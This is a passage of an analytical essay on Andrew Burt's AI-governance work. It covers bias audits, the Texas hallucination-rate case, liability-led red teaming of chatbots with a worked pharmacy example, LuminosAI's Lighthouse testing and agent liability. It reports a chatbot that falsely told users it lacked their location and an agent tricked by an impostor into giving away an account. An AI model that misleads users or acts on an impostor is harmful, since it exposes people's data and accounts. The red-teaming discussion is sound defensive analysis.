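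Defenders of principles accept much of this. The Atlantic Council (2021) called writing them a first step, and in many ways the easiest, but still considered broad agreement on the main concepts to be progress. It is harder to specify what justice or privacy requires in a particular setting. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* gives ethical frameworks a larger role, including identifying which disruptions are unjust and who is responsible for correcting them.

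Burt is right that principles without duties change little. The best reply to him is that nobody can choose a measurement without some principle. Somebody had to decide that 0.8 was a reasonable threshold and that selection rates mattered more than rejection rates. The law also protects only certain characteristics, so a model that systematically turns away poor people may pass every test in federal discrimination law. A company would need some idea of fairness beyond its legal duties to look for that harm or see it as a problem.

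### Bias that a ratio cannot find

The NIST publication that Burt and Hall co-wrote, formally Special Publication 1270, supports part of this reply. It warns against assuming that numbers are more objective than other observations, and against relying on technical fixes for social problems. Schwartz and colleagues divide the sources of AI bias into three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from institutions whose rules and habits favour some groups, even if nobody intends it. A company that has mostly promoted men will pass that history on to a model trained on its promotions.
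- Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in data or methods, such as an unrepresentative sample or a model that fits its training data too closely.
- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who design, use or oversee a system. A recruiter may trust a score simply because a computer produced it.

The three kinds of bias can occur together. In the hiring example, the promotion records carry systemic bias, a shortage of women in the data makes predictions about them less accurate, and recruiters who defer to the score notice neither problem. Collecting more data might fix only the second. Schwartz and colleagues also caution that being aware of a bias does not give people control over it, so putting a human in charge of the final decision is not a reliable remedy. This caution applies to the human review that Burt recommends elsewhere, because the reviewer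 may accept the model's errors.

They propose looking for bias throughout a system's life, starting before the design stage, when a company can still ask whether it needs AI at all. One safeguard, borrowed from model risk management, is to record the real-world value a company expects from a system and review that expectation later. They also state that nobody can reduce the risk of bias to zero.

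Burt and Hall's contribution to the work is uncertain. The draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, listed neither of them as an author. The final version listed both and added a section on discrimination law that responded to public comments. BNH.AI may well have contributed to that section, but the author list does not show who wrote it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

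This 2022 publication concerns bias, while NIST's better-known AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, covers AI risks in general. People sometimes confuse the two. NIST describes the framework as voluntary guidance that Congress told it to develop, and that it developed closely with the public and private sectors. The framework has four functions. An organisation maps what a system is for and whom it could harm, measures those harms, and manages them according to their importance. The fourth function, governance, sets the policies and responsibilities for the other three. A hospital, for example, might identify the patients whom a diagnostic model could fail, measure how often it fails them, and decide which failures to fix first.

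Burt predicted that the framework would set the "standard of care", the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable organisation. A plaintiff could then ask why a company had ignored an obvious precaution. He thought the framework's flexibility suited small organisations better than the EU's AI Act, which he considered systematic but inflexible. His prediction is plausible, since courts often look at industry practice when deciding negligence. But it depends on how judges use the framework, and general guidance may be hard to use against a company. For example, a hospital that calculated a single ratio and one that ran months of tests could both claim to have "measured" bias.

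Burt is a named author of Special Publication 1270, voluntary guidance on bias that states that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. The investment firm M13, which has put money into Burt's company, exaggerates when it claims in *Meet LuminosAI* that he "co-authored the US government's AI rulebook". M13 separately makes the more modest claim that he helped to develop the risk framework, which is also voluntary.

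### Preparing for regulation that moved

Burt advised companies to act before rules became binding. In August 2021 he told Vanian that it was bad practice to think about risk only after something had gone wrong, and earlier that year he had written about how to prepare for regulation. According to Monitaur's *New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?* (2021), a summary of his article, he found that the many regulatory proposals shared two requirements: companies would have to document the risks of each AI system and describe how they had dealt with each one. He also wanted more frequent reviews, with the most rigorous for the riskiest systems. Monitaur remarked that this would force most organisations to overhaul their practices, since they were used to auditing a system once.

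The EU's AI Act followed this general approach. Its main duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that an amending regulation, in force from 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed duties include automatic logging and keeping the logs for at least six months. Some transparency duties and a right to an explanation of certain decisions still took effect in August 2026.

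Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. By late May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state had enacted what Cozen O'Connor's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as a narrower law focused on transparency. Companies have to do much less to tell people about a system than to find and reduce its risks.

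The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Mithal, Ahn and colleagues report in *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* that the Trump administration asked Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome, but that many states have continued to legislate. The White House also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, Becker pointed out that an executive order cannot override state law without action by Congress, and that a separate voluntary review of AI systems places no obligation on developers that decline it.

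These events undermine a forecast by Burt's company, Luminos. In March 2025, its *Why the Compliance Burden on AI Is Increasing* predicted that the burden would intensify for multinational companies later that year, and warned of EU fines of up to 7 per cent of global revenue. That maximum applies to practices the AI Act prohibits outright, while breaches of the high-risk duties carry lower fines. Luminos was right that states would keep legislating, but lawmakers in Europe and Colorado postponed or removed some of the heaviest duties. Burt's 2021 advice is sounder, because a record of risks and remedies helps a company run its systems whatever the timetable. The case for spending heavily on such a record now depends more on existing discrimination law than on new AI laws.

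### New York City's public audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforceable since July 2023, is the most direct test of whether a specific, measurable duty changes what companies do. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Fisher Phillips explains that the employer must choose an independent auditor to examine the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, puts the penalties at $500 for a first violation, rising to $1,500.

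The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, including combinations such as Hispanic women, so it would reveal the problem hidden in the earlier four-group example. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and comply, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

BNH.AI carried out some of the first audits and found that the rules did not specify how many years of data to use, or how to count someone who had applied for dozens of jobs. An employer without enough data could pool its records with those of other companies, but the rules set no minimum for how much of the data had to be its own, so the results might describe other employers' applicants. BNH.AI also warned that software suppliers may be reluctant to help, since the law places no duties on them. Even a willing supplier may have only the scores, while only the employer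 knows candidates' race and sex.

Missing demographic data can greatly change an audit's result. BNH.AI noted that employers often have more demographic information about successful candidates than about those they rejected early. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the software selects 300 women and 500 men, so the true ratio of their selection rates is 0.6. The employer knows the sex of everyone selected but of only one in five of those rejected. The auditor then sees 300 of 440 women selected (68 per cent) and 500 of 600 men (83 per cent), a ratio of 0.82, and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. A published ratio means little unless the audit also reports how many candidates it left out and why.

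Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The 17 instances are not proven violations. An employer may have no audit on its website because it has broken the law, or because its software does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

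DLA Piper thinks this criticism may lead to stricter enforcement. Until it does, an employer with a poor ratio has more reason to fear publishing the result than to fear the city. BNH.AI warned that regulators and others may scrutinise published results that fall below traditional standards, and suggested that an employer might, after consulting its lawyers, publish an explanation alongside them. Local Law 144 therefore supports Burt's view that duties should be measurable, but also shows that a measurable duty achieves little if nobody checks whether companies comply.

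The publication requirement also limits his case for privileged audits, because a company cannot keep the required summary confidential. A company that is legally required to commission an audit will also find it harder to argue that it did so to get legal advice. In addition, the auditor must be impartial, whereas a lawyer serves the client. The arguments that protected Workday's bias tests are therefore unlikely to protect an audit whose results the employer must post online.

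Privilege can still protect an earlier, separate test. Suppose a company's lawyers design a confidential test that finds a ratio of 0.6. The company changes the software, then hires an independent auditor, who finds 0.85. The public sees only the second figure. Future applicants benefit from the fix, but people the old version rejected may never learn that the company had evidence of a problem.

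## Red teaming and automated legal testing, 2023–2026

From 2023 onwards, Burt worked mainly on testing chatbots and similar systems, first with red teams and later with software. A chatbot is harder to audit than a hiring model. An auditor can count how many women and men a hiring model selected, but a chatbot writes a new answer to whatever a user types, and nobody can list all the answers in advance.

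### What a chatbot can get wrong

In their opinion piece *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe the main risks. A chatbot may ask a user for confidential information, or reveal it to somebody else. It may give medical or financial guidance that sounds plausible but is wrong, or treat a protected group worse without anybody intending it. They argue that a company can face the same liabilities for misleading advice from a chatbot as from a person.

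Many companies rely on guardrails, which are filters around a model that block certain questions or answers. Guardrails run on every exchange, so they have to be fast and cheap, and most look for obvious problems such as threats or account numbers. In *AI Guardrails Are Not Enough*, Posniewski, Maietta and Burt (2026) describe two systems with problems that guardrails missed. One told users it had no precise information about their location, then gave a user directions from a starting point inferred from their internet address. The other took its advice only from an approved database, as its guardrail required, but the advice was potentially dangerous for some of the users who received it. These examples show how a filter can miss a legal problem, but not how often this happens. All three authors work for a company that sells additional testing.

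### The Texas case

A company can also be liable for what it says about its AI. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously false statements) below 1 in 100,000. State investigators found such figures "likely inaccurate", according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the state relied on its existing law against deceptive trade practices.

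Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Under a five-year settlement, the company must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and must tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check a random sample of *n* summaries and find no severe error, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Pieces had a second AI screen randomly chosen summaries and sent the ones it flagged to a doctor, so the doctor would not have seen a severe error that the second AI missed.

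Burt's company Luminos.AI published two accounts of the case, both signed by its team rather than by Burt. *A Landmark Case in Texas on GenAI Accuracy* (2025) explains that Pieces can either disclose its method or have an independent auditor verify its figures. *Old Laws Still Apply* (2026) wrongly describes independent verification as mandatory. It also speculates that Pieces settled quickly because it had little evidence to rely on, but a Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation had covered "extensive" written documentation. The company is right that old consumer law applies to AI, but Texas challenged an advertisement and set no minimum accuracy for medical AI, so the case gives little guidance on when a wrong answer is itself unlawful.

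### Planning a red team around liability

ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024) describes Luminos.Law's method. The post is unsigned, but its writer mentions "my latest article" in Harvard Business Review, so Burt almost certainly wrote it. He advises companies to test riskier systems more, often with outside testers. Lawyers first work out which harms would create the greatest liability, and the team then tries to produce those harms, called "degradation objectives". The team works under legal privilege and records its results in a standard form.

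Suppose an online pharmacy plans a customer-service chatbot that can see orders and answer questions about delivery and refunds. Its lawyers might choose these objectives:

| Degradation objective | Possible liability | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot promises a refund that the pharmacy does not offer | Contract or consumer-protection claim | The promise and the real policy |
| It reveals one customer's order to another | Privacy claim, since an order can reveal an illness | Which data appeared and what the tester had told the chatbot |
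| It advises a customer to change a dose | Injury claim, or unlicensed practice of a profession | The advice and a pharmacist's view of the danger |
| It helps customers with limited English less well | Discrimination claim | Answers to the same question in different wording |

The lawyers would then rank the objectives by materiality. False refund promises may be more common, but wrong advice about doses could injure somebody, so it might come first. A chatbot that only helps staff book meeting rooms might need only an afternoon of testing by colleagues. The pharmacy's chatbot handles health information, which justifies hiring outside testers. They also have less reason than colleagues to overlook mistakes.

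The testers then try to cause each harm. Burt's *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (2024) covers both manual and automated attacks, and counts bias and privacy harms among the degradation objectives, according to a library abstract. For each attempt, the pharmacy's team would note the chatbot's version, the number of tries and the result. Without this record, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or check that they have fixed it.

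Starting from liability gives the team a clear order of work, but harms that nobody can sue over come last. If the chatbot spends an hour giving a worried customer answers that don't help, the customer suffers but probably has no legal claim. A pharmacy that cares about this harm would have to include it for a reason other than liability.

### What red teaming can establish

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer and colleagues examined public examples from industry and a large body of research. They found that red-teaming exercises differed in who did the testing, what they tested and what happened to the results, and that the purpose was often vague. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. Their survey describes an early stage of the practice, but it supports one part of Burt's method, the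 use of degradation objectives, because a team that sets them has at least stated its purpose.

In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team reported that automation helped it cover more risks but that it still needed people to judge the results. The team also distinguished red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers score a system on a fixed set of questions. The paper describes the team's own work rather than an experiment, so it cannot show how many failures the team missed.

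Microsoft's testers sometimes play ordinary users instead of attackers. This weakens Burt and colleagues' criticism that red teaming concentrates on malicious input and so misses most of the risks in typical use. The criticism may be true of many red teams, but a company can choose to test ordinary use too. The pharmacy's fourth objective, for example, requires no attacker.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2025). They describe the work as manual and exploratory, done largely out of curiosity and for fun, and only partly out of concern about harm. People working this way can find failures that no checklist would include, but two teams may find different failures, so whether a test finds any depends heavily on who did the testing.

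A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it, because the testers choose their inputs to cause trouble. If 30 of 200 attempts get the pharmacy's chatbot to advise on doses, that does not mean 15 per cent of customers will receive such advice. Burt has been inconsistent about how much red teaming leaves out. In an interview for Red Clover Advisors' *AI Governance at Scale*, he said red teaming and safeguards together cover 80 or 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that red teaming misses most of the risks in typical use. He gave no measurements for either statement.

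The test results primarily serve the company that pays for them. Customers benefit if the company fixes what the testers find, but legal privilege may hide any failure it decides not to fix.

### One firm becomes two

Burt calls the shortage of reviewers a "math problem", because a few lawyers cannot check hundreds or thousands of AI systems by hand. Luminos.Law had built software for its own audits and wanted to sell it more widely. That required a full development team and outside investors, which the professional rules for law firms do not allow, so the founders set up Luminos.AI as a separate company. It launched publicly in April 2024 with $1.7 million, according to Reuters' *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm* (2024). One of its first products was a calculator that tests models for bias against legal thresholds. Burt told IAPP that such tests were "the floor"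 and that companies could add methods from existing research.

In January 2025 ZwillGen, a law firm that specialises in technology and privacy, announced that it was acquiring Luminos.Law's lawyers, data scientists, processes and technology (ZwillGen, 2025). Brenda Leong, Luminos.Law's managing partner, became director of ZwillGen's new AI Division, which red-teams and audits AI systems. The parties did not disclose the deal's value, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025).

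Luminos.AI, now called LuminosAI, was not part of the sale but remains close to ZwillGen. ZwillGen's profile of Burt lists him as a legal advisor to the firm and as LuminosAI's chief executive. ZwillGen's lawyers write policies and assessments that customers use on LuminosAI's platform. In *ZwillGen and LuminosAI Launch Automated AI Governance Package* (Schiller, 2026), LuminosAI disclosed that a ZwillGen affiliate had invested in it. ZwillGen is therefore not a disinterested adviser to customers who ask whether LuminosAI's tests are good enough.

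### Lighthouse and its constitutions

By 2024 Luminos.AI had a prototype called Judicial AI for use with generative AI. It used a written set of legal standards, called a "constitution", to train an AI "judge" that checked another system's answers. The company developed the idea into Lighthouse, which it launched in February 2026 for chatbots and AI agents.

A Lighthouse constitution consists of provisions, each mapped to a legal risk. Posniewski and colleagues write that LuminosAI has more than 100 provisions and groups them by use. A constitution for a system involved in job interviews would cover issues such as illegal questions, misuse of protected characteristics and consent to recording. According to LuminosAI's *Navigating the Global AI Regulatory Storm*, customers can select the jurisdictions that matter to them and exclude other rules. Lighthouse then tests batches of the system's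 outputs against each provision and reports the results in a plain-English document laid out like a legal memo.

For the pharmacy, a provision might be "Do not recommend a change of dose." Lighthouse could check 1,000 conversations and report how many broke the rule. The rule is simple, but if a customer asks whether to take two tablets and the chatbot quotes the leaflet, lawyers could disagree about whether it has recommended anything.

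Burt (2026), in *The Future of AI Governance Is Here*, reports that early Lighthouse customers cut approval times from weeks to minutes. Faster approval does not show that the decisions were correct. Testing that would require comparing Lighthouse's findings with those of experienced lawyers who had examined the same systems.

### Law that does not fit an instruction

Burt's main claim for Lighthouse is that it can test a system against any legal risk "that can be expressed as a declarative statement". He writes that if a company can tell an AI system "do this" or "don't do this", Lighthouse can measure whether the system complies. This is plausible for a rule such as "tell users that they are talking to an AI", but less so for two of the most important legal standards for Burt's work.

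The first is reasonable care. Nobody can measure whether a chatbot has followed the instruction "Take reasonable care when discussing medicines" without first deciding what is reasonable. A court decides that after the harm has occurred, usually by considering how likely and serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. It also looks at the company's conduct, such as whether the company acted on earlier complaints, which a transcript of the chatbot's answers would not show. In mid-2026, LuminosAI's *The Luminos Platform* described the standard of care for AI as "being written right now". Lawyers can replace the standard with more specific rules, such as "refer questions about doses to a pharmacist", but a chatbot could follow them all and the pharmacy could still be negligent.

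Disparate impact causes a different problem because it is a property of many decisions together. Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot grant goodwill refunds, and the chatbot grants them to 40 of 100 men who complain and 28 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.7, although each refusal may comply with the refund policy. A tester could send identical complaints under a man's name and a woman's name to see whether the chatbot responds to the name. But if the chatbot grants more refunds when complaints are worded insistently, and men in this group use such wording more often, the paired test will not detect the disparity. The pharmacy would need to know the sex of its real customers and compare their results.

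LuminosAI's *Lighthouse for GenAI & Agentic AI* lists "biased performance across users" among the risks that constitutions identify, but the company's mid-2026 description of its platform placed disparate-impact tests under older statistical models, where they are easier to run. Posniewski and colleagues acknowledge that legal risk often depends on context, intent and later use. Burt's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Lighthouse may be able to measure whether a system follows an instruction, but a lawyer still has to judge how well that instruction reflects the law.

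### "Free of legal risk"

On launch day, LuminosAI (2026) promised in a press release to help customers ensure that their AI systems were "defensible and free of legal risk". Burt's own post does not contain the phrase. The promise conflicts with Burt and colleagues' 2018 statement that nobody can "certify" a machine-learning model as free from risk at any point in its life. It also conflicts with the company's account of the Texas case, published a week earlier, which gave a 100 per cent probability that such systems will sometimes be wrong.

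Burt's next product announcement is more consistent with his older view. *LuminosAI Launches Monitors to Continuously Test for AI Legal Risk* (Burt, 2026) introduces software that keeps testing a system after launch, since many failures emerge only weeks or months later. A sample configuration in LuminosAI's *Monitors* applies a customer-service constitution to a chatbot whenever the company deploys it. A company would have little need for continued testing if one round could remove the legal risk.

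LuminosAI's mid-2026 platform description included a sample report in which a hiring system passed with no violations in 847 probes. By the same arithmetic as in the Texas case, even if the probes were a random sample of real use, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.35 per cent, or about 350 in every 100,000 interactions. If LuminosAI chose the probes some other way, the result is weaker evidence about real use. A clean report is useful evidence that a company took care, but a company that used it to advertise its system as free of legal risk would be making much the same kind of claim as Pieces.

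### Liability for AI agents

AI agents increase legal risk because they act as well as answer. *The Agentic AI Liability Gap* (2025), signed by the LuminosAI team, compares an AI agent to a person who negotiates on a firm's behalf. If that person makes a bad deal or misrepresents what the firm can do, the firm is still liable, and LuminosAI thinks the same principle applies to software. It advises companies to decide exactly what each agent may do, to keep records for auditing its decisions, and not to wait for new regulation.

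Burt told Red Clover Advisors that companies underestimate how much agents widen the range of things that can go wrong. He attributes most of the risk to how an agent is used rather than to its model. An agent that helps a developer write code in an isolated environment is much safer than one that sends emails outside the company, even if both run on the same model. He also worries about how quickly companies deploy agents. Some privacy teams had six months' notice of their company's first generative AI system, while others now get three weeks' notice of an agent or learn of it after launch.

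LuminosAI is broadly right about who is liable, but its comparison is loose. In traditional law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another. Software is not a person, so courts and legislators reach similar results on other grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

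These rules make it hard for a company to blame its software, but they do not settle how to divide the loss between the company that uses an AI agent and the one that supplied it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for an agent's actions as an emerging question. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) analyzes the problem as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who performs it. This helps identify what can go wrong in delegation, but an AI agent, unlike a human one, has no money to pay for the harm it causes.

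The contract between the two companies therefore matters a great deal, and Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that existing contracts may leave a gap. Its example is a customer-support agent that checks an account, resets a password and writes to the customer. Suppose the pharmacy uses such an agent, and an impostor deceives it at the first step. The agent then takes the next two steps, which are routine but together give the impostor the account. If customers lose $500,000 and the supplier's contract limits its liability to $20,000, the pharmacy may have to bear the other $480,000. The example also shows why testing single answers is insufficient for agents. LuminosAI said in mid-2026 that it evaluated whole sequences of actions, because individually lawful steps can together cause legal problems.

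### The product in late 2026

In mid-2026 LuminosAI still sold its tests mainly to legal and risk teams. Its software could approve low-risk systems automatically, but hiring tools and systems supporting medical decisions went to full legal review. By mid-November the company was marketing to everyone who builds agents, promising a test in seconds with "no coding or waiting for legal review". The user describes the agent and either supplies records of its conversations or lets the company generate test data. LuminosAI then chooses which risks to test, runs the test and ranks the fixes. It can also keep monitoring the agent after launch.

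LuminosAI's *Our Story* explains the change by noting that most people who now build AI at work are not engineers and have had no usable way to test it. The company also dismisses the common practice of asking one AI to grade another, though its own 2024 prototype used an AI judge. It seems to object to people doing this without first deciding what counts as a failure.

This approach could bring some testing to many systems that would otherwise have none. Somebody in the pharmacy's marketing department could build a chatbot in the morning and test it the same afternoon. But which risks are tested depends on how that person describes the chatbot. If they forget to mention that it can see prescriptions, the test may miss the most serious privacy risk, and there may be no lawyer involved to notice the omission. Customers can still consult ZwillGen's lawyers through LuminosAI's platform, but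 they don't have to. The company also encourages users to share the report with their manager, the IT team or "anyone who asks" whether they tested the agent, and sharing it that widely would make it very difficult to claim privilege.
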